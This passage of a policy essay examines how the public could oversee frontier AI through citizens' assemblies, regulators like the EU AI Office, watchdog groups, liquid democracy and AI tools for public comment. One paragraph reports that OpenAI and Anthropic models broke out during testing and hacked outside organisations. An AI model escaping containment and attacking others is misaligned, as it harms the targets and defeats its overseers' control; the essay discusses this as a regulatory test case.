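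Landemore's latest proposal is more ambitious. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), written with Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, argues that a global assembly independent of both governments and AI companies could help to slow the development of the most powerful models. Landemore and Tang compare the race between companies, and between the United States and China, to a stag hunt in game theory. Hunters who cooperate can catch a stag, the best outcome for all of them, but any hunter can leave to catch a hare alone, and then the stag escapes.

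Suppose a developer values a joint slowdown at 4, racing at 3, and slowing down while its rival races at 0. It should slow down only if it thinks its rival is more than 75 percent likely to do the same (4*p* > 3). On this view, companies mainly need assurance that their rivals will slow down too, and nobody has to force them. Landemore and Tang say this assurance requires a way to verify what each company does and a witness every side believes. Independent evaluators could do the verifying, but Landemore and Tang doubt that evaluators who are engaged by the companies and apply the companies' own safety thresholds could reassure a rival government.

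An assembly could plausibly set safety thresholds with more legitimacy than the companies can, but it is less clear that an assembly would make each company more confident that its rivals would comply. Members drawn by lottery can't inspect a training run, so they would rely on the same evaluators, and a government that distrusted the evaluators would have little reason to trust the assembly. A developer may also value winning the race more than a joint slowdown. It would then race even if it were certain that its rivals would slow down, so assurance would not help.

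### What non-participants make of the results

Normative arguments like Lafont's cannot establish whether people would accept an assembly's decisions in practice. Survey experiments suggest that many would, but only under some conditions. In an experiment with 3,102 Belgians, published in 2023, Lisa van Dijk and Jonas Lefevere compared decisions that politicians made alone with decisions they made after consulting an assembly. Consulting an assembly raised political support if the government adopted its recommendations in full, but lowered support if the government rejected them.

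A government that holds an assembly on AI and ignores it may therefore do more harm than one that does nothing, because it gives people evidence that taking part is useless. But the experiment measured reactions to a description of events that respondents had to read. Most people would never hear about a real assembly, so ignoring it would do the government little damage. The Belgian members said they were surprised by how little interest the country's media took in their work.

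In a 2023 study, Jean-Benoit Pilet and colleagues surveyed people in 15 Western European countries and found that support for assemblies also depended partly on whether respondents thought an assembly would agree with them. More encouragingly, support was highest among people with less education, little confidence in their own political competence, and a low opinion of political elites. These groups include many of the people whom consultations miss.

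In Northern Ireland, James Pow and colleagues found in 2020 that people were more inclined to see an assembly as legitimate if they thought its members were like themselves. This is a practical reason for organisers to worry about a panel where 65 percent of members are politically engaged, since a person who never follows politics may see it as a group of the people who usually take part.

### Who chooses the question and the speakers

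Organisers can strongly influence an assembly without breaking any rules, because they decide what it discusses. Jessica Rhodes, a member of the Snohomish County assembly, wanted more time on AI's effects on the environment. She told Sanford that the organisers had been "very dismissive" and kept bringing the conversation back to the set question. They replied that they had to keep members focused on what the council had asked. Both positions are reasonable, since 29 people can't settle everything in six days, but whoever writes the question can leave out the subject that worries residents most.

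The choice of speakers matters as much. In Switzerland, an EPFL professor introduced the members to AI and spoke again on the second day. One of the 20 proposals then called for long-term funding for AI research and named EPFL first among its examples. This doesn't show that anyone manipulated the members, who may have sincerely admired what they saw. They rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, but that is weak evidence that the speakers were balanced, because people who have heard mainly one side can't easily notice what is missing.

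Speakers at Snohomish County's assembly included a city council member who also works for the technology company Dell, and the head of Civic Marketplace, a company involved in government purchasing. Civic Marketplace also supported Barrett and Greene's article about the assembly, which is very complimentary and quotes the company's head at length. Academics and a law professor spoke too, so companies did not dominate the list, but it does show that companies with products to sell can quite easily get a chance to address an assembly.

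Members in both Belgium and Switzerland became more favourable to AI. In Belgium, their agreement that AI threatens jobs fell from 2.9 to 1.5 out of 5. They may have learned that some of their fears were exaggerated, but they had also spent the first day watching demonstrations of 15 AI products. Neither assembly had a comparison group that heard from different speakers. A simple test would be to split the members at random for the first weekend, let the industry choose the speakers for one group and its critics choose them for the other, and then compare the two groups' views. Everyone could hear the other speakers the following weekend.

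Companies could also lobby the members directly. Under Snohomish County's rules, winning over six of the 29 would have been enough to block any recommendation. But members don't need campaign donations and serve for only a few weekends, so companies have less to offer them and less time to lobby. Organisers can reduce the risk further by keeping names private until the end and holding secret votes, as Snohomish County did.

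Organisers also have to watch their contractors. In 2018 the organisers of Ireland's assembly discovered that a recruiter had found seven replacement members through personal contacts instead of knocking on doors at random. They removed all seven. By then the assembly had finished its work on abortion.

### Why Ireland held a referendum and France did not

Ireland is the usual example of a successful citizens' assembly. Flanigan and colleagues say that two Irish assemblies led to the legalisation of same-sex marriage and abortion. Ireland's constitution still banned abortion in almost all cases when 99 citizens, chaired by a judge, spent five weekends on the subject between November 2016 and April 2017. In the final votes, 64 percent of the members supported allowing abortion without restriction as to reasons, at least in early pregnancy, which went much further than most politicians had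 expected. A parliamentary committee broadly agreed, and in May 2018 voters removed the ban by 66.4 to 33.6 percent.

The closeness of 64 and 66 percent is good evidence that an assembly can represent a country well. But the Irish public was already highly engaged. Campaigners had fought over the ban for 35 years, the death of a woman whose doctors had refused her an abortion had caused outrage in 2012, and more than two million people voted. The assembly gave politicians a safe way to act on an issue that a large part of the public already cared about.

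The constitution also required a referendum to remove the ban, so voters made the final decision. Voters do not always agree with an assembly. In March 2024 they rejected two constitutional changes on family and care that had grown out of a later assembly's work, with 67.7 and 73.9 percent voting against, after the government had altered the wording the members proposed. Irish governments can also let a recommendation lapse by not holding a referendum, as they did when an earlier convention asked for a vote on lowering the voting age to 16.

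France's Citizens' Convention on Climate had a bigger task and more explicit promises. From October 2019, 150 citizens worked out how to cut the country's greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40 percent from 1990 levels by 2030, in a spirit of social justice. President Macron said he would pass their proposals "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or directly into regulation. He immediately rejected three of the 149 proposals, including a tax on dividends, and ministers and legislators weakened many of the others. The members had asked for a ban on domestic flights where a train could make the journey in under four hours, but the law set the limit at two and a half. In early 2021 the members gave the government an average of 3.3 out of 10 for how it had treated their proposals. The promised referendum on adding climate protection to the constitution never took place, because the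 two houses of parliament could not agree on the wording.

Affected industries did much of their lobbying after the citizens had finished, when the proposals were with ministers and parliament. Late lobbying is probably the bigger danger for an assembly on AI too, because a company doesn't need to influence 40 strangers if it can wait and lobby officials it already knows.

The Irish members answered basically one question, and everybody could see whether the government had acted on the answer. The French members produced 149 proposals for several ministries, and each proposal faced its own organised opponents and had few organised supporters. Most AI policy looks more like the French case. An assembly might do better to answer one question, such as whether developers should need a licence before releasing their most powerful models, than to write a complete programme. An Irish parliamentary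 committee has called for an assembly on AI, and the assembly's prospects will depend partly on how narrow its question is.

### A permanent assembly in East Belgium

A single assembly dissolves after it reports, so nobody is left to ask what happened to its recommendations. The German-speaking part of Belgium, which has its own parliament and just under 80,000 people, created a permanent system in 2019. A council of 24 citizens, who serve for 18 months, chooses the subjects and convenes a separate assembly of up to 50 people drawn by lot for each one. Members of parliament must debate the recommendations in public with the citizens who made them and give reasons for rejecting any. The council then monitors whether the government does what it agreed to do.

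This makes an assembly much harder to ignore, and the government no longer chooses its subject. Parliament can still refuse, but it has to explain why. A bad explanation will harm a politician only if voters or journalists notice it. A permanent council is also easier for lobbyists to target than a temporary assembly, because they know where to find it and when its members' terms end.

East Belgium is also small enough that Landemore's equal chance of selection gives each adult a realistic chance of serving. If it held the maximum its rules allow, three assemblies a year with 50 members each, about one adult in eight would serve over 50 years. A large country could get closer to that figure by holding assemblies in every town, but towns have little power over AI developers.

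A standing body would also be faster. In Snohomish County, almost a year passed between the council's vote to hold an assembly and the final recommendations, and AI developers can release several generations of models in that time. But no assembly could meet quickly enough to respond to an accident. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests that assemblies could instead set limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency, and review afterwards whether they acted legitimately. For example, members could decide that officials must suspend the release of any model whose developer has skipped its promised tests. If a developer did skip them, a new group of citizens could later question officials in public about whether they had followed this rule.

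## Delegating oversight to expert agencies, watchdog groups and chosen delegates

A rule that officials must suspend a release works only if an official has the legal power to suspend it and follows AI closely enough to know when to do so. Citizens who meet for a few weekends can't do that job, so they have to rely on delegated oversight, in which an agency, an organisation or a person acts for people who don't take part. Most people can safely ignore AI governance if the delegate is good, but they may not find out for years that it is bad. The danger depends on who appoints the delegate, who can remove it, what information it can get, and how it behaves when nobody is checking its work.

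### Why politicians give power away

In the 1990s, the political scientist Giandomenico Majone made an influential case for independent regulators. He argued that elected politicians can't make credible long-term promises, because the next election gives them reasons to break their word. Suppose a minister requires developers to test their models. Shortly before an election, a developer offers to open an office in a marginal district if she waives one test, and she may well agree. Developers can predict this, so they have less reason to take the rule seriously. An official with a fixed term and no election to fight can refuse more easily, and may stay long enough to learn the subject.

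Majone thought people had good reason to accept such an agency if a statute gave it a narrow goal, it had to publish its reasons, and courts could overturn its decisions. But he thought agencies should pursue only aims that benefit nearly everyone, and elected politicians should keep the decisions that take from some people and give to others. By that standard, an agency could decide whether a model would help someone make a weapon, but not whether households or technology companies should pay for new power lines.

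Central banks are the most favourable example. Governments that set interest rates themselves are tempted to cut them before an election, which brings a brief boom and then higher prices. In 1993 Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers found that developed countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation, without slower growth or higher unemployment. Few voters follow interest-rate decisions closely, so this is encouraging evidence that experts can serve a public that pays them little attention.

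An AI regulator would find it hard to copy the model of an independent central bank. A central bank usually has a published target, such as 2 percent inflation, and people can tell roughly from grocery prices whether it is failing. AI safety has no comparable number, so outsiders can't distinguish an agency that prevents a disaster from a negligent one that has been lucky. The economist Adam Posen also argued in the 1990s that countries with low inflation owed it to a financial industry that strongly opposed inflation and defended the central bank, rather than to the bank's independence. An AI agency's most attentive constituency would be the companies it regulates, and many of them would like it to do less.

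Critics of technocracy, or rule by experts, object that experts often make moral choices that look technical. The political theorist Robert Dahl made this criticism of nuclear weapons policy in 1985. Physicists could calculate what a warhead would do, but that gave them no special authority on how many deaths a country should risk to deter an enemy. An AI agency that calls a model acceptably safe has likewise decided how much risk other people should bear. A legislature could set the limit itself, for instance a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe per year, and ask the agency only whether a model exceeds it. But nobody can yet estimate such small risks with much confidence, so the agency would still have a lot of discretion.

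### The EU's AI Office

The European Commission's AI Office has had strong powers over developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, explains that the office can first demand documents, then evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and finally require the developer to fix, restrict or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Google's parent company, Alphabet, 3 percent would be more than €9 billion. By comparison, California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

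The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) also lets the office demand a model's source code and its weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. The office can ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have, and can make the developer stop recording what the evaluators do, so the company can't learn which tests to prepare for. A developer that refuses the Commission faces a fine, whereas METR has only Sam Altman's promise of employee-like access.

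In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. This is close to the power Frances Kelsey had over thalidomide, except that the Commission must first find an apparent breach of the AI Act.

However, the office does not meet Majone's standard of independence. An annotated text of *Article 92* shows that the Act defines the office as a function of the Commission, so the Commission appoints its staff and can reassign them. The Commission also negotiates trade deals and wants a European AI industry. McNeil (2026) notes in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* that recent EU fines on American technology companies annoyed President Trump. A commissioner who hopes for a trade deal may therefore have a reason to delay a case.

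She could often do so without breaking the law. If the Act's scientific panel formally warns that a model is dangerous, the Commission may use its powers but does not have to, according to *Article 90* in the European Commission's online guide to the Act. Voters have no direct way to punish the delay. The European Parliament can dismiss the whole Commission by a two-thirds majority, but it is very unlikely to do that over one neglected AI case.

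The European Commission's AI Office is also short of staff. Before the new powers took effect, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). McNeil reports that the Commission then added 38 people to monitor AI companies. Even if all 38 joined the 40, the total of 78 would be about half of the 160 that the think tank Pour Demain recommends for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

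The office's first big test came just before it got its powers. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July 2026, and Anthropic then said that its own models had also broken out during testing and hacked three organisations. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, published by Tech Policy Press, quotes a trade group for small technology companies complaining that "Europe's response to it has been silence". The Commission asked both companies for information in October. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings to open in December or January. They had not opened by 6 December, and a spokesperson said the Commission was still assessing the replies.

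Four months is not especially slow for the Commission. Christoph points out that it opened its first case under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, within months of the law taking effect, but that none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year. A bigger worry is that the AI Act exempts research, and both break-outs happened during testing. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers them, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the same doubt. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks. If the Act does not cover such testing, the office could inspect a model on sale, including its weights, but have no say over a more dangerous one still in the laboratory.

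Under *Article 93*, the European Commission can also end a case by accepting a developer's commitments to reduce a risk and making them binding. Binding commitments would be much better than the voluntary promises that developers can now break freely. But much of the evidence would stay confidential, so outsiders would struggle to tell whether the Commission had settled for too little.

### Institutes that test but cannot compel

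Most governments with a specialist AI body have given it less power than this. The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, rely on voluntary agreements. Ministers can also redirect such bodies easily. In June 2025 the US commerce secretary renamed the American one, dropping "safety" from its title, without needing a vote in Congress.

An institute in this position needs the developer to invite it back, so even honest staff have a reason to soften their conclusions or share them only with the developer. Public attention would help, because a developer that shut out the institute would then look as if it had something to hide. Without that attention, shutting the institute out does little harm to the developer's reputation.

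These institutes can still be valuable if they work with more powerful bodies, like the ombudsmen Bovens described. Christoph mentions an international network that includes the EU, the United States, the UK, Japan and South Korea and is developing shared methods for evaluating AI. A test designed in London could then support a case in Brussels, where a developer that refuses testing risks a fine.

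### Private verifiers and who pays them

Governments short of expert staff could license private companies to oversee AI developers. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, proposed this approach in 2019 and called it regulatory markets. The government would set a goal, such as a maximum accident rate, and the private regulators would decide how to pursue it. Every developer would have to hire a licensed regulator but could choose which one. The government would monitor the regulators and revoke the licence of any whose clients missed the goal.

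The American non-profit Fathom promotes a newer version, in which developers would volunteer for checks by "independent verification organisations" and get some legal protection in return. Under SB 813, a 2025 California bill, the attorney general would have approved the verifiers, and developers they certified would have had a defence in lawsuits over harm. The bill stalled in committee that year. California legislators also removed a requirement for independent audits from the state's law on advanced AI before passing it, so developers must disclose how far they used outside evaluators but don't have to use any. The EU's voluntary code of practice calls for outside evaluation of the riskiest models, with exceptions such as when a developer can't find a qualified evaluator.

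A lax verifier is more dangerous when its certification gives developers legal protection. Someone harmed because a developer skipped a test can try to sue, but she may lose much of that chance if the verifier has certified the developer.

Developers would also be tempted to choose lax verifiers. Suppose a strict verifier delays 20 percent of models, a lax one delays 2 percent, and each delay costs the developer $100 million. Choosing the lax one saves $18 million per model on average, which is probably far more than any difference in fees. The threat of losing their licence discourages verifiers from being lax, but only if the government can tell which ones are lax before something goes wrong.

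Private verification can work if the company under inspection neither chooses nor pays the inspector directly, as an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat showed. Factories there had to get yearly pollution audits from private companies, which they chose and paid themselves. The auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. In the experiment, published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned private auditors to some factories, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent other engineers to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a factory was within the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

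The European Commission has partly applied this lesson. Before it appoints an outside expert to evaluate a model, it must consider whether the expert has had a contract with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. The rule is sensible, but the people who know most about testing advanced models often learned by working with developers. Christoph describes the pool of qualified evaluators as already small, and a strict reading of the rule would shrink it further.

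### How delegation failed with the Boeing 737 MAX

American aviation shows what can happen when a regulator lets a company choose its own inspectors. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has too few engineers to check every part of a new aircraft, so for decades it has let some of the manufacturers' employees approve work on its behalf. The FAA used to appoint these employees individually, and they reported to FAA staff. Under a system that covered Boeing from 2009, Boeing picked them and they reported to Boeing managers.

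The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which tended to push its nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS that automatically pushed the nose down, relying on a single sensor at a time. During development, Boeing made MCAS much more powerful, but key FAA officials did not learn of the change. Boeing also persuaded the FAA to leave the software out of the pilots' manual. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings caused MCAS to force down two aircraft, in Indonesia and Ethiopia, killing 346 people.

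The FAA's delegates were Boeing employees, so they had the access that outside evaluators of AI models want, but they lacked protection from their employer. A congressional investigation in 2020 cited an internal Boeing survey from 2016 in which 39 percent of the delegates who replied said they had perceived undue pressure. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, though a jury later acquitted one of them of fraud. The FAA had the legal power to stop the aircraft throughout, but it had delegated so much of the work that it didn't know enough to do so.

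Few people outside the industry had followed any of this. In early October 2018 Congress passed a law pressing the FAA to delegate more to manufacturers, and the first crash came within weeks. The FAA then estimated that the aircraft might have 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime without a fix, but let it keep flying until after the second crash. Public pressure led to hearings only after that crash, and in December 2020 to a law requiring the FAA to approve the employees whom manufacturers pick for the delegated work. AI failures may be harder to notice and explain than plane crashes, which everyone can see and investigators can usually trace to a cause.

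### Giving a watchdog group the regulator's powers

In 1991 Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed giving a public-interest group a role alongside the regulator in overseeing a company, an arrangement they called tripartism. The group would see all the information the regulator sees, take part in its negotiations with the company, and be able to sue or prosecute under the same law. Health and safety representatives in the Australian state of Victoria have some of these powers. Their fellow workers elect them, and since 1985 they have been able to stop dangerous work and order an employer to fix a hazard.

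Ayres and Braithwaite explained the idea with a game between a company and a regulator. The company either complies with a rule or evades it. The regulator is either flexible, overlooking small faults and giving advice, or strict, penalising everything it can. The payoffs here are invented, and higher numbers are better.

| | Regulator is flexible | Regulator is strict |
|---|---|---|
| Company complies | Company 3, regulator 3 | Company 0, regulator 4 |
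| Company evades | Company 6, regulator 1 | Company 1, regulator 2 |

If the company and the regulator meet only once, the company does better by evading and the regulator by being strict, no matter what the other does. They end up with payoffs of 1 and 2, although both would prefer 3 and 3. If they meet repeatedly, they can reach 3 and 3, because the regulator can be flexible while the company complies and turn strict when it doesn't. Ayres and Braithwaite wanted regulators to cooperate this way because it achieves compliance with fewer lawyers.

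But a friendly relationship also makes capture easier. The company gets 6 if it evades while the regulator stays flexible. It can then share its gain with officials through favours, such as an easy working life or a good job after they leave. A favour worth 2.5 leaves each side with 3.5, which is better for both than honest cooperation but worse for the public.

Now suppose a watchdog group can read the files and sue, and that the company would lose 4 if the group won. The regulator still needs a favour worth more than 2 to go along with the evasion, which leaves the company with less than 4. If the group would catch the evasion and win at least a quarter of the time, the company's expected loss is at least 1. Evasion then leaves it with less than 3 on average, and it could have had 3 by complying, so it has no reason to offer the favour. The group may never need to go to court, and nobody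 outside it needs to follow the subject.

The company could also try to buy off the group. In the example, after a favour of just over 2 for the regulator, it has a little less than 1 left. If the group would keep quiet for a donation worth 0.5, the regulator stays captured. This is why Ayres and Braithwaite wanted the group's position to be contestable, so that other groups could compete for it. If two rivals could also expose the deal and take the group's place, the company might have to pay 0.5 to each of the three, or 1.5 in total, which is more than it has left.

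Contestable appointment helps only if the rival groups are independent of each other. Campaign groups on AI often depend on a few wealthy donors, and groups with the same donor might all go quiet together. A captured regulator would also choose a tame group if it made the appointment. Letting public-interest groups elect one of themselves avoids that, but it may favour whoever has the most allies in a small professional circle. A group can also fail by being too zealous. If it sues over every trivial fault, complying no longer protects a company from lawsuits, so the company might evade the rules and hire better lawyers instead.

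EU law gives no public-interest group this position for general-purpose AI. Only businesses that build on a model can use the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), and they can comment before the Commission drops a case they started. The accused developer's outside lawyers and technical experts can read the Commission's file if they agree to keep it secret. Legislators could let a consumer or safety group appoint a few people to read the file on the same terms. Trade secrets would be a weak objection, since these rules already let outsiders see them.

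### Lending a vote to someone who knows more

Officials, companies or other campaigners choose each of these delegates. Liquid democracy would let citizens choose their own. Each voter can vote on an issue herself or give her vote to anyone, who can pass it on again. She can also take it back, so she can remove a bad delegate more easily than a bad regulator. Someone who finds AI policy dull could lend her vote to a friend who follows it closely.

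Delegation can make a group less accurate if too many people choose the same delegate. By the jury theorem, if 101 voters are each right 60 percent of the time, their majority is right about 98 percent of the time. If they all defer to one person who is right 70 percent of the time, the group is right only 70 percent of the time. Each voter has chosen someone more accurate than herself, but the group does much worse because no other votes can outweigh the delegate's mistakes. The table assumes that errors are independent and that delegates hold roughly equal numbers of votes.

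| Who decides for the 101 | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| All 101, each right 60 percent of the time | 98 percent |
| 1 delegate, right 70 percent of the time | 70 percent |
| 11 delegates, each right 70 percent of the time | 92 percent |
| 25 delegates, each right 70 percent of the time | 98 percent |
| 51 delegates, each right 70 percent of the time | Over 99 percent |
| 5 voters, each right 60 percent of the time, with nobody delegating | 68 percent |

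Kahng, Mackenzie and Procaccia proved in *Liquid Democracy* (2018) that this problem is general. They assumed that voters delegate only to people more competent than themselves, and that each voter decides using only what she knows about the people around her. Under these assumptions, any method of delegating that sometimes improves on direct voting will do noticeably worse in some large groups. Capping how many votes one person can hold solves the problem, but requires a central authority to track everyone's delegations.

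*In Defense of Fluid Democracy* (Halpern, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) replied that the theorem depends on unusual social networks in which many people know the same few experts. In the paper's models, anyone can delegate to anyone, with some randomness in the choice. It proved that the largest delegate's share of the votes then shrinks towards zero as the electorate grows, and that delegation does no harm in large groups. This result is reassuring if people find delegates in many different places, but less so for AI, where a handful of famous researchers and executives get most of the attention.

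The last row of the table may be the fairest comparison for a disengaged public. If 96 of the 101 people would otherwise abstain, even the worst kind of delegation, with a single delegate, does slightly better than leaving the decision to the other five.

People who delegate and then stop paying attention are vulnerable to later events that mislead their delegates. *Liquid democracy under vote correlation* (Gilbert, Schmid and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when voters choose delegates before a public report that may be accurate or misleading. Suppose each of 101 delegates is right 90 percent of the time after an accurate report but only 40 percent after a misleading one. If the two are equally likely, each delegate is right 65 percent of the time on average, so a voter who is right 60 percent of the time in either case seems to gain by delegating. But after a misleading report, the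 delegates' majority is right only about 2 percent of the time, which lowers its overall accuracy to about 51 percent. If 101 such voters ignored the report and voted directly, their majority would be right 98 percent of the time. The paper's safest remedy is to delegate only to someone who would do better than the voter whichever report arrives, but a voter who doesn't follow the subject would struggle to identify that person.

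### What happened when people tried it

The German Pirate Party, which campaigned on internet freedom, ran the largest experiment with liquid democracy of its time. Members used the online platform LiquidFeedback to propose and vote on policies. One linguistics professor collected so many delegated votes that, in *Der Spiegel*'s words, his "vote was like a decree".

*Voting Behaviour and Power in Online Democracy* (Kling, Kunegis and colleagues, 2015) analysed about 499,000 votes that members cast on the platform between 2010 and 2013. Most voters held no delegated votes and a few held a great many, and this inequality grew over time. But about 85 percent of outcomes would have been the same without any delegation, and powerful delegates who could have reversed a result did so only about a third of the time. Kling and colleagues attribute this restraint partly to votes being public and members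 being able to withdraw their delegations at once, but they warn that it might not last.

Members do not seem to have chosen delegates mainly for their views. Before one member delegated to another, the two had voted the same way 61 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for two random members. The public record made delegates easy to check, but this helped only if someone checked. Argument over the powerful delegates also damaged the platform, as many users became inactive while the party debated whether the system was democratic.

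Liquid democracy has since spread to decentralised autonomous organisations, groups that manage shared money and software through votes recorded on a blockchain. Members usually get votes in proportion to the digital tokens they own. A 2024 study by Andrew Hall and Sho Miyazaki found low participation in these organisations, even though members had money at stake and could delegate. Choosing a delegate takes some attention, and people who ignore votes often don't choose a delegate either. Liquid democracy may therefore help busy people more than people who have lost interest.

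Facebook had already tried asking its users directly. From 2009 it let them vote on policy changes and promised to obey the result if at least 30 percent of active users took part. In December 2012 it proposed changes that included abolishing these votes. About 669,000 people voted, and 88 percent of them opposed the changes. But Facebook had around a billion users, so the threshold was roughly 300 million, and turnout was less than a tenth of a percent. The company treated the result as advisory and abolished the votes.

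Delegation would hardly have helped the users trying to stop Facebook's change, since each voter would have needed to hold about 450 votes to reach the threshold. The way Facebook wrote the rule mattered more. A minimum turnout normally protects absent people from a small group that wants to change something, but here the company wanted the change and the small group opposed it. If Facebook had needed 30 percent of its users to approve the change, the same low turnout would have blocked it.

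## AI systems as monitors and as representatives of absent citizens

Most of Facebook's billion users probably never heard about the vote that ended their right to vote. An AI system could have read the company's proposal for them and sent a warning. A more ambitious system could have worked out what each user wanted and voted on their behalf. Monitoring of the first kind helps people who are already watching get more done, but representing people who aren't watching is much harder to justify.

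### Cheaper reading

Suppose a campaign group wants to check 1,000 company filings against the companies' promises. Each filing takes two hours to read, and 20 of them reveal a broken promise. Reading all 1,000 would take 2,000 hours, about a year's work for one person. If an AI model correctly flags 18 of the 20 and wrongly flags 49 of the other 980, the group has to read only 67 filings, which takes 134 hours. It misses two broken promises, but without the model it might have read only a few dozen filings and missed nearly all of them.

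Some journalists already work this way. In February 2025 the American newsroom ProPublica used a language model to help check a senator's list of more than 3,400 science grants that he said promoted left-wing causes. One grant, to study mint plants, was apparently listed because its description contained the words "diversify" and "female". CalMatters, a non-profit newsroom in California, uses AI to transcribe the state legislature's hearings and to alert reporters to unusual votes or donations.

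Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, used AI to search 12 countries for public services that AI-written requests might be straining. The search produced 2,288 candidates, 84 of which met their criteria after human checks. They took web addresses from the log of pages the model had visited, so the model could not invent a source.

These projects watch governments, which publish a great deal. AI can't compare a developer's promise with test results that the developer keeps to itself.

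AI companies have the same tools, along with more computing power and earlier access to new models. This advantage may matter less for reading than for writing. A company that already pays staff to read every draft of a rule gains little when reading gets cheaper, whereas a group with one lawyer may, for the first time, be able to read them all. But a company can always write more. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, says that sophisticated challengers already fill the record of American rulemakings with studies and objections to give themselves grounds to sue. With AI, each extra objection takes almost no work to write, while officials still have to answer the significant ones.

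### When anyone can write a submission

People were flooding public consultations with fake comments before chatbots existed. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) cites research finding that millions of comments to an American regulator about net neutrality (the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally) appear to be fraudulent. New York's attorney general found in 2021 that a campaign funded by the broadband industry had produced more than 8.5 million fake comments, and that a college student on the other side had submitted 7.7 million under made-up names. Officials could spot many older fakes by their repeated wording, but AI can word each one differently.

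The 84 cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected include consultations on local plans in Britain, environmental assessments in Germany and energy policy in Japan. Officials said AI was involved in 58 of the cases. In 87 percent, people used AI to generate text and did the rest of the process by hand. Some submissions to German social courts were over 4,000 pages long.

This evidence is weaker than it may seem. Schmitz and colleagues included only cases that an official or a reputable outside source had linked to AI, and they say they cannot tell from the data how much of any surge AI caused. Some of the increases began before ChatGPT's release in 2022. Most of the cases also seem to involve ordinary people acting in good faith, so part of what officials call flooding may be participation that used to be too difficult.

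Flooding officials with comments can drown people out even when it is done honestly. Suppose 1,000 people write to officials who have time to read 1,000 comments properly. If somebody adds 19,000 generated comments that look just as genuine, a random sample of 1,000 will include only about 50 from the people who wrote in. Officials could select comments by quality instead, but Caputo says they already favour sophisticated parties whose objections threaten a lawsuit.

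Governments' responses to a flood of submissions can do more harm than the flood itself. German and Japanese authorities dismissed consultation responses in batches, and the Japanese authorities also blocked some internet addresses. Australia considered bringing back fees for freedom-of-information requests, which would hurt journalists and campaigners who rely on those requests. In 14 of the 84 cases, governments made submitting harder, which tends to deter poorer people most. Identity checks would let officials limit how often each person can comment, but they might discourage an employee who wants to criticise her company anonymously.

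### A proposal for AI-assisted public comment

Caputo thinks AI could instead repair the American comment process, and cites a recent air-quality standard to show its problems. Changing one number took the Environmental Protection Agency three years, 700,000 comments and a 200-page explanation.

The proposal has three layers. First, the agency would publish a plain explanation of each draft rule, along with a chatbot that answers questions about a person's circumstances and cites its source documents. Second, software would help people write comments by asking how the rule affects them, what they dispute, what evidence they have and what they would prefer, though they could still send an ordinary letter. Third, software would group all the comments by issue, and the agency would answer each group and disclose how it had weighted different kinds of comment. Identical letters would count as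 a sign of public concern but not as separate evidence.

The second layer could especially help someone who knows that a computer program stopped her benefits but doesn't know which clause of a draft rule would affect that program. The third is riskier, because an agency would be using its own software to sort criticism of itself. A demand to scrap a system could easily end up in a group labelled "accuracy concerns", much as families' main objection went missing from Allegheny County's records. Publishing every comment along with its group would let outsiders check the sorting.

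Caputo also suggests that agencies work with leading AI companies to build the chatbots. This would be a bad idea when the rule is about those companies, because they would be helping to explain to the public a rule they may be lobbying against. The agency could instead run a freely downloadable model on its own computers. But even an excellent chatbot helps only the people who use it, and most people don't know the draft rule exists.

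### Predicting an absent citizen's vote

Software could represent people who never open the chatbot by predicting what they would say. The operator gives an AI model data about each person, such as her age, education and answers to earlier questions. The model predicts how she would vote on a proposal, and the operator adds up the predictions. Researchers call a model of a particular person a digital twin.

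Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo tested the idea in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (2024), using 8,719 choices that 267 Brazilians had made between pairs of policies from the 2022 presidential candidates' programmes. They trained models on half of the participants and then predicted the other half's choices from personal characteristics, including political leaning. According to the version reprinted in Gudiño-Rosero's *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), the best model was right 76.7 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. The models usually did better than assuming that people always want what their own side's candidate proposes. But they were less accurate for conservatives than for liberals, and less accurate for people without a college education than for those with one.

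Those models are old, but newer ones have a similar problem. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras, 2026) had two models predict how thousands of Americans had voted in three presidential elections. For the 2020 election, both were right about 85 percent of the time, but this is less impressive because they were given each person's ideology. The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between the actual Democratic share in three groups and the share predicted by the more advanced model, Claude Sonnet 4.6.

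| Group | 2012 | 2016 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | −8.5 | −9.4 | −10.6 |
| Women | +3.3 | +8.6 | +3.5 |
| People with at most a high school education | −4.7 | −7.6 | −10.8 |

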